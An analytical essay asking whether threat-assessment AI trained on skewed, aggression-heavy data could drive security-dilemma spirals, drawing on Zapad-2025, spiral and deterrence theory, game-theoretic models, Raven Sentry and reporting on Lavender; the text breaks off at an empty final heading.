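# Would threat-assessment AI trained on worst-case data drive security-dilemma spirals?

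## What are threat-assessment AI, worst-case training data and the security dilemma?

Threat-assessment AI is software that uses intelligence reports, satellite imagery and intercepted signals to estimate whether another state is preparing to attack. Armed forces are now buying and building it. One worry is that software trained mainly on examples of aggression may treat ambiguous acts as hostile by default, and that a government acting on its output may alarm a rival into behaving worse. This worry combines a claim about machine learning with a much older claim about how states misread one another.

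Such software would have to judge the purpose of military activity like Zapad-2025 (*zapad* is Russian for "west"), an exercise that Russia and Belarus held close to NATO's eastern border in September 2025. Nobody seriously disputed that troops had gathered and were practising, but people disagreed about why.

Senior Ukrainian officials warned that Russia could use the drills as cover for another attack from Belarus, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the drills "very aggressive", The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The previous exercise in the series, Zapad-2021, masked Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine, according to Vakulina (2025) in Euronews. The broadcaster DW reported that it also gave Russian forces an opportunity to stay in Belarus for several months.

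Another reading is that the exercise was coercion, and that Russia wanted to frighten its neighbours but had no plan to fight them. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) says one use of the exercise series is to intimidate the West. *Zapad 2025* from PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, points to the disinformation campaign around the drills and to the 21 drones that flew into Poland just before the main phase.

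But Russia and Belarus hold the exercise every two years and take turns as main host, which looks like routine training. European Pravda's *Belarus and Russia launch Zapad 2025 exercises, raising NATO concerns* (2025) relays the official Belarusian account that the troops were practising to repel aggression, which would mean the organisers were afraid of NATO.

Most of the details fit more than one of these explanations. According to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, the drills took place mainly in north-eastern Belarus, a choice that Minsk presented as de-escalatory. A suspicious reader could see it as an attempt to lower the neighbours' guard. Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* gives a Lithuanian intelligence official's figure of some 8,000 troops exercising in Belarus, only 2,000 of them Russian. The 2022 exercises that masked the invasion of Ukraine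 had involved nearly 30,000 Russian troops there. The small number counts strongly against an imminent attack, but it does little to distinguish coercion from training or fear. The exercise ended without an attack, which is also consistent with all three of those explanations.

### Capability, intent and warning

A threat assessment judges what a rival can do (capability) and what it means to do (intent). Satellites can photograph much of the capability, but analysts mostly have to infer the intent, and seeing forces move helps them do so. Batchelder (2022), in *Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique*, contrasts an armoured brigade parked in its garrison with the same brigade moving toward a border, and argues that capability in action is the better guide to what a state plans.

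An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate capability, not intent. Grabo (2002) rejected this rule in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she wrote in the early 1970s after some twenty-five years as a US warning analyst. She argued that policymakers want to know what will happen, and that capability can be harder to estimate than intent. American analysts, for example, overestimated Soviet missile strength in the 1950s and repeatedly underestimated the size of ground buildups. She also held that an extraordinary buildup of force is often the most important single sign of intent, because states do not ordinarily build up forces on that scale without expecting to use them. Her advice is sensible, but its weakness is that a state that expects to be attacked will build up its forces too.

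Timing makes the inference even harder. CIA's *Strategic Warning* explains that the preparations outsiders can see most easily, large deployments and the movement of supplies, often begin weeks or months before an attack. Once these preparations are complete, the state can attack more or less when it chooses.

Indications and warning is the intelligence practice of watching for listed signs that tend to precede an attack. Grabo distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step, listed in advance, that a rival should or may take before hostilities, such as calling up reservists. An indication is information suggesting that a rival is actually taking such a step. The analyst's final product is a judgement of whether there is a threat of military action.

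That judgement can be wrong in two ways. A miss is failing to predict an attack that happens, and a false alarm is predicting one that doesn't. An agency can always reduce its misses by sounding the alarm on weaker signs, but it will then raise more false alarms unless it also finds better evidence. Warning agencies developed in response to a miss, Pearl Harbor, which shaped their habits.

### How a model learns what an attack looks like

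The software comes in several kinds. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked for a tool that would combine radar, live video, satellite imagery and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts", with a delay of no more than five seconds. Much of that is tactical warning, the detection of an attack already on its way. Strategic warning concerns whether a rival means to attack at all, and Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, see promise in using AI to monitor, for instance, Chinese or Russian troop activity around the clock. A military command could also use a general-purpose language model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding such a model data about recent Russian troop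 movements and asking it for ways to deter.

Suppose a developer wants software that can sort events like Zapad. She collects past cases and describes each in the same terms: number of troops, distance from the border, fuel moved forward, and field hospitals set up. She gives each case a label, such as "attack preparation" or "exercise", which is the answer the software should give. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. For each case, the training program compares the model's estimate with the label, then adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next estimate closer. After many rounds, the model can give a probability for a new case. Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct. The model learns which signs go with which label in the collection and how common each label is there.

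A language model is first trained on text without labels. As CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains, it turns words into numbers, calculates what is most likely to come next, and improves by practising this prediction on very large amounts of writing. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* describes fine-tuning as a way to change which outputs the model is likely to produce. For threat assessment, the examples might be old intelligence reports, each paired with the conclusion the developer wants the model to reach. Fine-tuning can also use people's preferences between competing answers, but the answer people prefer need not be the correct one, as Aalto University's *Large Language Models* notes. If reviewers prefer vigilant answers, this training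 will make the model more vigilant, whether or not those answers are correct.

### Worst-case data

Worst-case data are training examples, real or invented, that developers choose mainly because they show or assume enemy aggression. Choosing which situations enter a training or test set is called scenario selection, and some selection is unavoidable. It can skew a dataset toward aggression in three ways, which people often confuse even though the fault lies in a different place in each.

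The training data may contain too many attacks. For example, a developer might collect the run-ups to a hundred wars and, for balance, a hundred military exercises that came to nothing. Even if every label is correct, the base rate (how often an event occurs among all the cases in which it could have) is badly wrong, because half of the collection ends in war and far fewer than half of the world's exercises do. A model that applies this proportion to new cases will start each one with far too high an estimate of the chance of war.

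The labels on everything else can also be biased, even if attacks appear in the right proportion. A cautious official might label Zapad-2025 "attack preparation, not carried out", and nobody could prove her wrong. Hindsight does not always settle the question. Grabo recounts that some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. If a file on those units had closed in July, it would have looked like a false alarm. If labellers treat every such doubtful case as hostile, the model learns that common, weak signs mean attack, and correcting the number of wars in the collection will not fix this.

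Invented scenarios, such as wargames, staff exercises and synthetic data (examples that people or programs make up), have a different problem. Whoever writes a warning scenario has usually decided on the attack before writing the first report, so every sign leads to it. There is no version in which the same fuel convoys appear and the troops go home. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 with a similar gap. The memorandum, about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, covered what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

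A careful agency could end up with data like these even if it isn't alarmist. Attacks are rare, so a representative dataset would contain very few, but a model needs many examples to learn to recognise them. Balakrishnan and colleagues observe that most repositories of conflict data hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while developers would ideally have tens of thousands. The obvious remedy is to add more real attacks or invent some. The harm a missed attack can do is another reason to add them, and *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* opens its case with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the signs that were missed beforehand.

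Written records also tend to omit correct judgements that nothing will happen. Grabo notes that analysts may go months or years without stating in print that China is unlikely to attack the islands off its coast, because nothing has changed. She also advises that the best material for an indicator list is a crisis that ended in war, since in one that fades away some doubt will always remain about which steps were real preparations. This is reasonable for compiling a watch list, but training data chosen this way would leave out most of the cases that show how often the same steps lead nowhere. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognise this gap, reporting that very little data on what stabilises a situation after a crisis is gathered systematically with AI training in mind. The simulation they propose would represent stabilising factors as well as risks.

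### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another less safe. John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no higher authority to protect them acquire power because they fear attack. Their power makes others insecure, the others prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins. Jervis's example is the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which menaced every state with a coast or colonies, whatever Britain intended. Poland's reaction to Zapad-2025 is a similar case. The Kyiv Independent reported that Poland closed its border with Belarus, held its own exercise with more than 30,000 troops, and said that it was deploying 40,000 along its borders with Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. These were understandable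 precautions, but a Belarusian analyst would have found many of them on a list of warning indicators.

A security dilemma can produce a spiral even when no state is mistaken. *Three Types of Spirals*, a teaching note by Van Evera, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself. It separates tragic spirals, in which each state knows it is threatening the other but sees no safer course, from spirals that rest on error. In one kind of error-based spiral, a state injures a rival's interests without realising it, takes the angry response as unprovoked, and answers with more hostility. Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception. The argument about AI mostly concerns these conflicts, because better assessment could stop a spiral that rests on a mistake but could do much less about a tragic one. The argument also assumes that the rival mainly wants security.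 Under the deterrence model, in which an expansionist state attacks because others looked weak or irresolute, suspicion would be the safer error.

### The five links

For worst-case data to drive a spiral, five things have to happen in turn.

1. Selected data biases the model, so that it gives hostile intent a higher probability than the evidence warrants.
2. The bias survives into the output. Developers can correct for a lopsided collection, test the model against quiet periods, or raise the threshold for an alert, and the bias has to get past all of that.
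3. Officials act on the assessment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this likelier, and ordinary distrust of a new tool would make it less so. The tool in the Defense Innovation Unit's call should also be able to feed automated workflows, which would leave officials fewer chances to object.
4. The rival sees the action as a threat. It has to notice the extra patrols or the closed border, and it has to conclude that they are more than a precaution.
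5. The rival's response returns as evidence of hostility. Jervis shows how natural the step is. A state that believes its own purposes are plainly defensive will conclude that only an aggressor could object to them. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation contemplating aggression had cause to fear it, and said of any that complained, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

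The argument needs all five, so it fails if any one of them clearly fails. It also needs a comparison with human analysts working without the software, since they can expect the worst on their own. The claim worth testing is that the model makes their expectation stronger, quicker to form or harder to correct.

If the links do hold, the rival's mobilisation feeds back into the model within days and raises its next threat estimate. Over years, it also enters the archive used to build later training sets. A developer who finds a record of a state moving its forces to the border during a crisis will label that state hostile, with good reason as far as she can tell.

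## When does assuming hostile intent cause conflict, and when does it prevent it?

Whether that developer has labelled the rival correctly depends on why the rival moved its forces. A frightened state and a state bent on conquest may both send troops to the border in a crisis. Threatening a frightened state tends to make it more dangerous, which is the case the spiral model describes. The deterrence model describes the other case, in which giving way to a state bent on conquest tends to encourage it.

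### How fear feeds on itself

In 1951, the historian Herbert Butterfield described "Hobbesian fear", in which people know they mean the other side no harm but forget that the other side can't see into their minds. Robert Jervis developed this idea into the spiral model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, as Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recount in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022).

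Suppose state A wants only to keep what it has, and buys tanks because it can't rule out an attack by state B. The tanks' defensive purpose is so obvious to A's leaders that they assume B knows it too. B's leaders can see the tanks but not the motive, so they buy tanks of their own. A's leaders now reason, as Acheson did about critics of the NATO treaty, that B has nothing to fear from them and so must be planning to attack. A buys more tanks. B's leaders have been reasoning about A in the same way, so each side takes the other's purchases as confirmation of what it already suspected.

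Jervis argued in 1978 that leaders who miss this will see no drawback to arms except the expense. When in doubt, they will "play it safe" by buying more and give little thought to addressing the rival's grievances. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note on Jervis's book, explains why the process continues even when punishment fails. If one side punishes the other and the other becomes more belligerent, the punisher concludes that the punishment was too mild.

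Some spirals are not caused by misreading what the rival wants. Van Evera describes leaders who deliberately threaten a rival because they wrongly believe that threats generally make others give way. In a tragic spiral, nobody is mistaken. Before 1914, for example, Germany lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both at once, so even a peaceful German government, in Jervis's view, would almost have had to plan to defeat one of them quickly.

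### Why concessions can invite attack

Herz did not think the security dilemma explained every conflict. He made an exception for Nazi Germany, which he thought might have been driven by ambition rather than fear. The deterrence model is about rivals of this kind.

An expansionist state demands a province and threatens war, and the defender makes the first mistake by handing the province over in the hope of satisfying it. The expansionist state concludes that the threat worked and makes a larger demand. Eventually the defender decides to fight for what is left and says so, but by now the expansionist state takes the warning for a bluff. It pushes further, and a war begins that an earlier refusal might have prevented.

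Concessions are most dangerous when they add to the rival's strength. A state that gains a mountain pass may be able to take land it couldn't reach before, and its aims can grow as a result. According to the MIT note, a strong rival is also more likely than a weak one to think the other side conceded out of fear rather than because the rival's claim was just.

According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the deterrence model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist and has few interests in common with the defender. It also assumes that the adversary understands that the defender is peaceful, takes concessions as weakness, and judges the defender's resolve in one dispute by its conduct in others. The adversary's understanding that the defender is peaceful matters a great deal, because it means that extra troops won't frighten the adversary and that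 firmness has few drawbacks beyond the expense. In the spiral model, leaders wrongly believe that their rival understands they are peaceful.

### Which model fits

The rival's motives matter most, but dividing rivals into hostile and not hostile is too crude. Glaser separates greed, the wish to expand for reasons other than security, from insecurity. A state can have either, both or neither, and he argues that Jervis's two models leave out states that have both. A defender has to be firm with such a state, yet firmness may also frighten it. Even a state with no greed may start a war if it thinks its safety requires one, so a defender may need to deter it too.

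This is a problem for software trained to predict attacks, because the label "attack preparation" fits a state about to strike out of either ambition or fear. Even a perfectly accurate prediction doesn't reveal the motive. The rival may not know its own motive either. The MIT note describes aggressors that forget each act of aggression afterward. Such a state would see a firm response as unprovoked, so appeasing it may be safer.

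The next condition is whether offence has the advantage. Jervis says it does when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. If defence has the advantage, a state can survive its rival's first move, so it can wait for clear evidence. If offence has it, a state that waits may lose, so both sides have reason to act on weak signs. Jervis adds that leaders who have learned from frequent wars become quick to read ambiguous evidence as aggression.

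It also matters whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If the two look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious. But a Japanese spokesman at the London naval conference of 1930 reasoned in much the same way about the United States, because the Americans insisted on limiting Japan to 60 per cent of their own strength in heavy cruisers when Japan wanted 70. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. Many weapons are also hard to classify. Salvador de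 Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the interwar disarmament talks, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, whatever the balance between offence and defence. If he is right, a biased assessor would mostly add to competition that would happen anyway.

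Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?* that exaggerating a rival's hostility can cause war and so can underestimating it, but nobody has good figures for how often each happens. One reason, according to notes on adambrown.info about an article by Jervis (1988), is that scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurately states see each other in peacetime. The theory therefore has much the same gap as the warning archives. Jervis did suspect that decision-makers would be wise to correct for a "tendency to be excessively vigilant" (quoted by Booth and Wheeler in Immerman and colleagues).

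### Learning from costly signals

Jervis also observed that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls this logically flawed, because evidence that fits hostile and defensive motives equally well should not change a state's assessment of its rival. Assuming the worst can also make overly provocative policies seem justified.

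The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked what would happen if states made no such errors. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) describes a game between two states, each of which is either greedy or interested only in security. Before acting, each receives a private message about the other, which represents intelligence gathering and can be wrong. Each state is therefore unsure what the other wants and what the other believes about it. They then choose whether to build arms and whether to attack.

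In this game, suspicion can grow even when every state reasons well. Greedy states and frightened security seekers both have reason to build arms, but security seekers that feel safe do not. So if B thinks A might feel safe, A's new tanks are some evidence that A is greedy.

States can use the same reasoning to reassure each other. A state that holds back when a greedy one would have built arms gives evidence that it is harmless, and Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and wars, are especially likely to do this. Their restraint has to carry some risk, because an aggressor would also make a concession with no military value, but a concession that left a state defenceless would be too dangerous. Mistrust therefore need not escalate if one state can take that risk and the other can learn from its restraint. In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International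 Relations*, Kydd went further and concluded that spirals between two security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts.

### When no signal can reassure

How much a state learns from a signal depends on its prior, the probability it gave to a hypothesis before weighing the evidence of the present case. Suppose that a security seeker is four times as likely as a greedy state to pull a division back from the border. An observer who starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the other state is greedy will lower it to 20 per cent after one withdrawal. An observer who starts at 95 per cent will lower the estimate to 83 per cent after one withdrawal, 54 per cent after a second and 23 per cent after a third.

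A strong hostile prior therefore slows learning without stopping it. The rival must give up real military strength three times before the observer reaches the level of trust that an undecided observer would have reached after one withdrawal. In the meantime the observer goes on treating the rival as an enemy, and the rival may well stop after the first withdrawal.

An observer learns nothing from a conciliatory act if they have an explanation for it that fits hostility equally well. The political scientist Ole Holsti found this pattern, known as the "inherent bad faith model", in John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, and described it in *The belief system and national images* (1962). Dulles took hostile Soviet acts as proof of hostility, and conciliatory ones as proof that weakness had forced a hostile government to retreat. In the example, this amounts to thinking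 that a greedy state under pressure is just as likely to withdraw the division as a peaceful one. An observer who starts at 95 per cent then stays there, however many divisions the state withdraws.

A state that believes pressure produced its rival's concession will expect more pressure to produce another, so it responds to conciliation with a harder line. This is worse than simply learning nothing from the concession. The expansionist state in the deterrence model reasons the same way when its victim gives way, so a security seeker that reads every concession as weakness will look a good deal like an aggressor to its rival.

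None of this shows that Dulles was wrong about the Soviet Union. Jervis later called the Cold War a "deep security dilemma", in which the two sides shared an interest in controlling nuclear weapons but were also ideological enemies with real reasons to undermine each other. The bad faith model is flawed because someone using it would reach the same conclusion about a peaceful rival. Dulles did eventually change his mind. Stalin died in 1953, but according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Dulles and President Eisenhower didn't alter their view of the Soviet Union until 1956, despite years of change there.

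### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), models these arguments in a single set of games. It defines mistrust as uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, misperception as seeing the rival's actions imperfectly, and misunderstanding as not knowing what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. Much of what Jervis called misperception counts as mistrust under these definitions.

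Their simplest game has two states that choose at the same moment between a peaceful and an aggressive act. Each may be a normal state, which would prefer mutual peace, or a bad one, which is always aggressive. For a normal state, mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual aggression 0. Being aggressive toward a peaceful rival is worth *g*, which is less than 1, and being peaceful toward an aggressive rival costs *l*. A normal state will risk the peaceful act only if it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is no higher than

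(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If *g*, the value of striking first, is 0.5 and *l*, the loss from being struck, is 1, the cutoff is about 33 per cent. If offence has more of an advantage, so that *g* is 0.8 and *l* is 2, the cutoff falls to about 9 per cent. The cutoff measures how much suspicion peace can survive, so the drop puts a number on Jervis's point about offence.

Peace is possible only if both states are below the cutoff, and even then it is not certain. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A thinks B is probably bad. A will be aggressive, and B knows this, so B is aggressive too. This happens whether or not A's suspicion is accurate, but it depends on B knowing about the suspicion. The game assumes that each side knows how much the other distrusts it.

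Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the states take turns acting, and assume that a peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is bad, and then sees what looks like aggression. If one peaceful act in ten looks aggressive, A's estimate rises to 53 per cent. If only one in a hundred does, it rises to 92 per cent. A state that rarely misreads peaceful acts has good reason to trust what it sees, so each mistake does more damage.

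The outcome over many rounds depends on whether each side knows when the other has misread it. If A can see that B has misread a peaceful act, A understands why B turns aggressive and doesn't hold it against B. A keeps acting peacefully until B reads A correctly, and two normal states always reach lasting peace eventually.

If the misreading is private, two normal states may never reach peace. If A acts peacefully and B mistakes this for aggression, B is aggressive on its own turn. A doesn't know about the mistake, so it sees aggression that might well come from a bad state, and it responds with aggression. B takes this as a continuation of what it saw at the start. For some levels of initial mistrust, one mistake in the first round is enough to keep the two states in conflict forever.

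The result depends on the strong assumptions that states care only about the present round and that a bad state never becomes a normal one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that forward-looking leaders could break a trap by accepting a loss now to find out whether their rival would respond to a peaceful act.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider states with short memories, which know that they are in conflict but not how it began. These states fall into conflict after a misreading and later try peace again, because a long conflict is weak evidence about the rival when a single mistake at any point could have started it. Kydd expected spirals between normal states to become rarer as information improved, but in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, better information makes such spirals start less often and last longer. The share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero even when misreadings become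 extremely rare, unless initial mistrust also falls toward zero. Sharper satellite images would therefore not be enough to offset a hostile prior in threat-assessment software.

### What a biased assessor would do

Suppose the true chance that a rival is aggressive is 5 per cent and a biased model estimates it at 15 per cent. The error changes nothing if the cutoff is about 33 per cent, but it rules out peace if the cutoff is 9 per cent. The same bias could therefore be harmless between two states that can easily defend themselves and disastrous between two that can't.

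Secrecy would make a spiral harder to escape. An intelligence agency does not usually tell a rival that its software has classified the rival's exercise as preparation for an attack. The rival sees only the response, perhaps extra patrols or a mobilisation, and has to guess the reason. If it guesses wrong, the misreading can go uncorrected and keep both sides in the spiral.

If a rival is expansionist, the biased model would be right about its motive. It might prompt a government to arm in time or to refuse a concession that would have led to further demands. But deterrence also requires the rival to expect that it will be punished if it attacks and left alone if it doesn't.

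Acemoglu and Wolitzky's deterrence game shows what happens when the second part weakens. The attacker is tempted to strike, and the defender wants to answer aggression with aggression and peace with peace, but the defender's warning system sometimes reports an attack when there was none. A defender who always retaliated after an alarm could still deter the attacker if false alarms were fairly rare, though it would sometimes retaliate when there had been no attack. But a defender who knows some alarms are false won't always retaliate, and the attacker can exploit this. With the payoffs from the first example, raising the rate of false alarms from 5 to 20 per cent raises the chance of an attack from about 2 to about 9 per cent. If the system always reports an attack, the attacker gains nothing by holding back, so it attacks.

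A fixed bias could also be right about a rival in one decade and wrong in the next. Jervis thought that French suspicion of Germany may have fed hostility in the 1920s, while British readiness to see Hitler's grievances as limited was a disaster in the 1930s. With a rival that is both greedy and insecure, too much suspicion and too little are dangerous at the same time. Glaser (2024), in *Fear factor*, notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that no such simple answer exists for an insecure one. An official can't tell from a high estimate of the chance of attack which kind of state she is facing, so she can't tell from it whether sending more troops to the border would make an attack more or less likely.

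## What do real threat-assessment systems learn from?

Armies rarely explain how they train warning software. One of the few detailed accounts is *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024), which describes a model of the same name that predicted insurgent attacks near the end of the American war in Afghanistan. Spahr is a US Army colonel who took part in the project, and he was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at NATO's Kabul headquarters when it began.

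### Raven Sentry

As American troops left in 2019 and 2020, the headquarters lost informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts, while insurgents attacked more than usual. Its intelligence officers wanted at least 48 hours' warning of attacks on district and provincial centres, the seats of local government. They set up a small team at the special operations headquarters and hired engineers from Silicon Valley.

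The engineers had no security clearances, so the team used only unclassified sources, which determined the attacks the model would learn from. Analysts looked for past attacks in commercial databases of press reports, because an attack big enough to make the news was probably big enough to show up in commercial satellite images and on social media. For each attack, they searched the preceding several weeks for warning signs at mosques, religious schools, known meeting places and insurgent routes. They split many of the events into parts and labelled each part so that software could read it. The team then trained the model on three databases of past attacks.

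The analysts also drew on their knowledge of the war. Some of their templates went back to the Soviet occupation of the 1980s, and a few recent attacks matched Soviet-era ones in place, season and weapons. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30 per cent lit and it wasn't raining. The model adjusted its risk estimate for such conditions, but it usually issued a warning only when several unusual events occurred together, such as movement along an old infiltration route or local people behaving as if they expected an attack.

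Like the crises that Grabo recommends for watch lists, files built backward from attacks don't show how often the same signs appear without an attack following. A crowded mosque goes into the file if insurgents attacked the district centre a week later, but an equally crowded mosque in a quiet month goes in only if somebody looks for it. The team must have had some idea of ordinary activity, since the model flagged departures from it, but Spahr doesn't describe how they chose quiet periods or how many they used. He says analysts improved the model by highlighting important signs of insurgent aggression, which he compares to "liking" a song so that a music app plays more of the same kind. He mentions no equivalent for signs that weren't followed by an attack, although the model also kept learning from events as they happened.

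By October 2020, the analysts judged Raven Sentry about 70 per cent accurate, and it began running full-time. In testing it had responded to more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, mostly with over 48 hours' warning. Analysts used it to write weekly reports that named a place and a period of danger, such as the provincial centre at Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July.

These results are hard to interpret. Spahr doesn't define accuracy, so 70 per cent could be the share of attacks that the model caught or the share of its warnings that came true. He also doesn't report how many attacks it missed, how many warnings it gave or, most importantly, its false-alarm rate. Suppose the team watched district centres for a total of 1,000 weeks, insurgents attacked in 50 of them, and the model caught 35 of those attacks. If it also raised an alarm in 1 per cent of the quiet weeks, about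 four in five of its warnings would be right, but at 10 per cent only about one in four would be.

The long warning periods also make it easier to predict an attack correctly. If insurgents attack a centre at random, once a month on average, a blind guess that they will attack within a given twelve-day period will be right about a third of the time.

The team deliberately accepted false alarms. They tuned the model like a cancer screen, which doctors set to catch as many tumours as possible even though it will worry some healthy patients. This makes sense if a better test follows, and the analysts did treat each warning as a raw report to check against classified imagery and intercepted signals. Spahr says they also taught new colleagues about the model's weaknesses so that they wouldn't trust it blindly.

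### When nobody doubts the enemy's intent

People in Kabul already knew the Taliban were hostile, so the model only had to predict where and when they would attack. Its labels were based on events that had clearly happened, and attacks were frequent enough for analysts to learn from their mistakes within weeks. A false alarm could waste an aircraft's time, or do worse harm because the warnings also helped operators position strike aircraft. But it was unlikely to turn a peaceful neighbour into an enemy.

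This changes when the rival is a state at peace. A model used on Zapad-2025 would have to estimate whether Russia meant to attack at all, and a label such as "attack preparation, not carried out" would depend on somebody's opinion of Russian motives. Attacks between states are also so rare that an analyst might wait a whole career to find out whether the model works. A warning can even make its own accuracy harder to check. If a government sends troops to the border after an alarm and no attack comes, the troops may have deterred an attack, or none may have been planned. The same problem could arise in Afghanistan, but frequent attacks there gave analysts more chances to test the model.

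Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry as demonstrating the clear advantages AI could have in forecasting geopolitical events. But I think the project is decent evidence only that software can find recurring patterns in a war with frequent attacks, and weak evidence that it can detect whether a state intends to start a war.

### Who counts as hostile: the labels in Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for those characteristics in data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

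A source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He said it also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. Civil defence workers may phone many of the same people as militants, but they also phone people any rescue worker would call. If their records are labelled "operative", the model learns to treat these ordinary calling patterns as signs of militancy and will give higher ratings to other civilians who share them.

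A loose definition can also hide the errors it causes. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved it for sweeping use. But affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its armed wing, so a checker who counts any affiliation will mark a wrongly selected civil defence worker as correct. Even if the 90 per cent figure is accepted, 3,700 of the 37,000 people whom the system marked at its peak would have been marked by mistake.

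That error rate may not have held, because officers changed the rating at which a person became a target. A senior officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had run out of targets, and that under broader definitions the system flagged police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured on one sample is a poor guide to errors after officers lower the threshold, because the people added are those the model was less sure about. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, expects occasional mistakes from any such system but finds no indication of a process for correcting this one while it was in use.

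The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

+972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. His account supports the general description of the method and is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. The claim about civil defence workers has weaker support, because it comes from a single anonymous source.

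Lavender rated individuals, not states, and misjudging a person is different from misjudging a government's plans. The reporting doesn't show that any army trains strategic warning software the same way. The labelling problem could still carry over, because "attack preparation" is at least as vague as "Hamas operative".

### Datasets that keep the peace

Academic forecasters keep peaceful cases in their data. The best-known example is ViEWS, a violence early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Its data include a row for every country in every month, whether or not anyone was killed. A country that has no killings for ten years contributes 120 rows, so the model can learn how rare violence is and which conditions are usually present when it is absent. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention a competition in which ViEWS compared models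 of conflict in Africa.

Other datasets have a row for each news event. GDELT, a very large one, uses software to turn news articles into records of who did what to whom. A border where nothing happens produces no articles and so no records, while a clash may produce dozens. The software can also mistake several reports of one clash for several clashes. These databases do include cooperation, such as summits and aid deliveries. But a developer who trains a model on the records without adding the uneventful days will teach it that borders are more violent than they are.

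ViEWS also relies heavily on news, since researchers compile most of its figures for conflict deaths from press reports. It has the advantage of keeping months without reports in the data, but a month without reports can mean either that there was no violence or that no journalist was near enough to see it.

Adding quiet months wouldn't be enough for strategic warning either, because most of them are too easy to predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that policymakers don't need software to tell them that Denmark will probably be more stable than Niger. A model could do very well on thousands of such comparisons and still fail on an exercise like Zapad. It needs cases in which a state moved troops, fuel and field hospitals to a border and then took them home, so that it can learn to distinguish an exercise from an attack. ViEWS was built to forecast violence, mostly within countries, and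 a row with no deaths doesn't record whether an army spent that month preparing for war.

The choice of test cases can hide the same gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest checking whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Arab Spring from what analysts knew at the time, but a model that predicted disaster every day would pass that test. They propose a better test for the integrated simulation they hope to see later, using both conflicts that broke out and conflicts that didn't. They also want to add synthetic data at that stage, which would worsen the shortage of peaceful cases if the data described mostly attacks.

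### What armies say they are building

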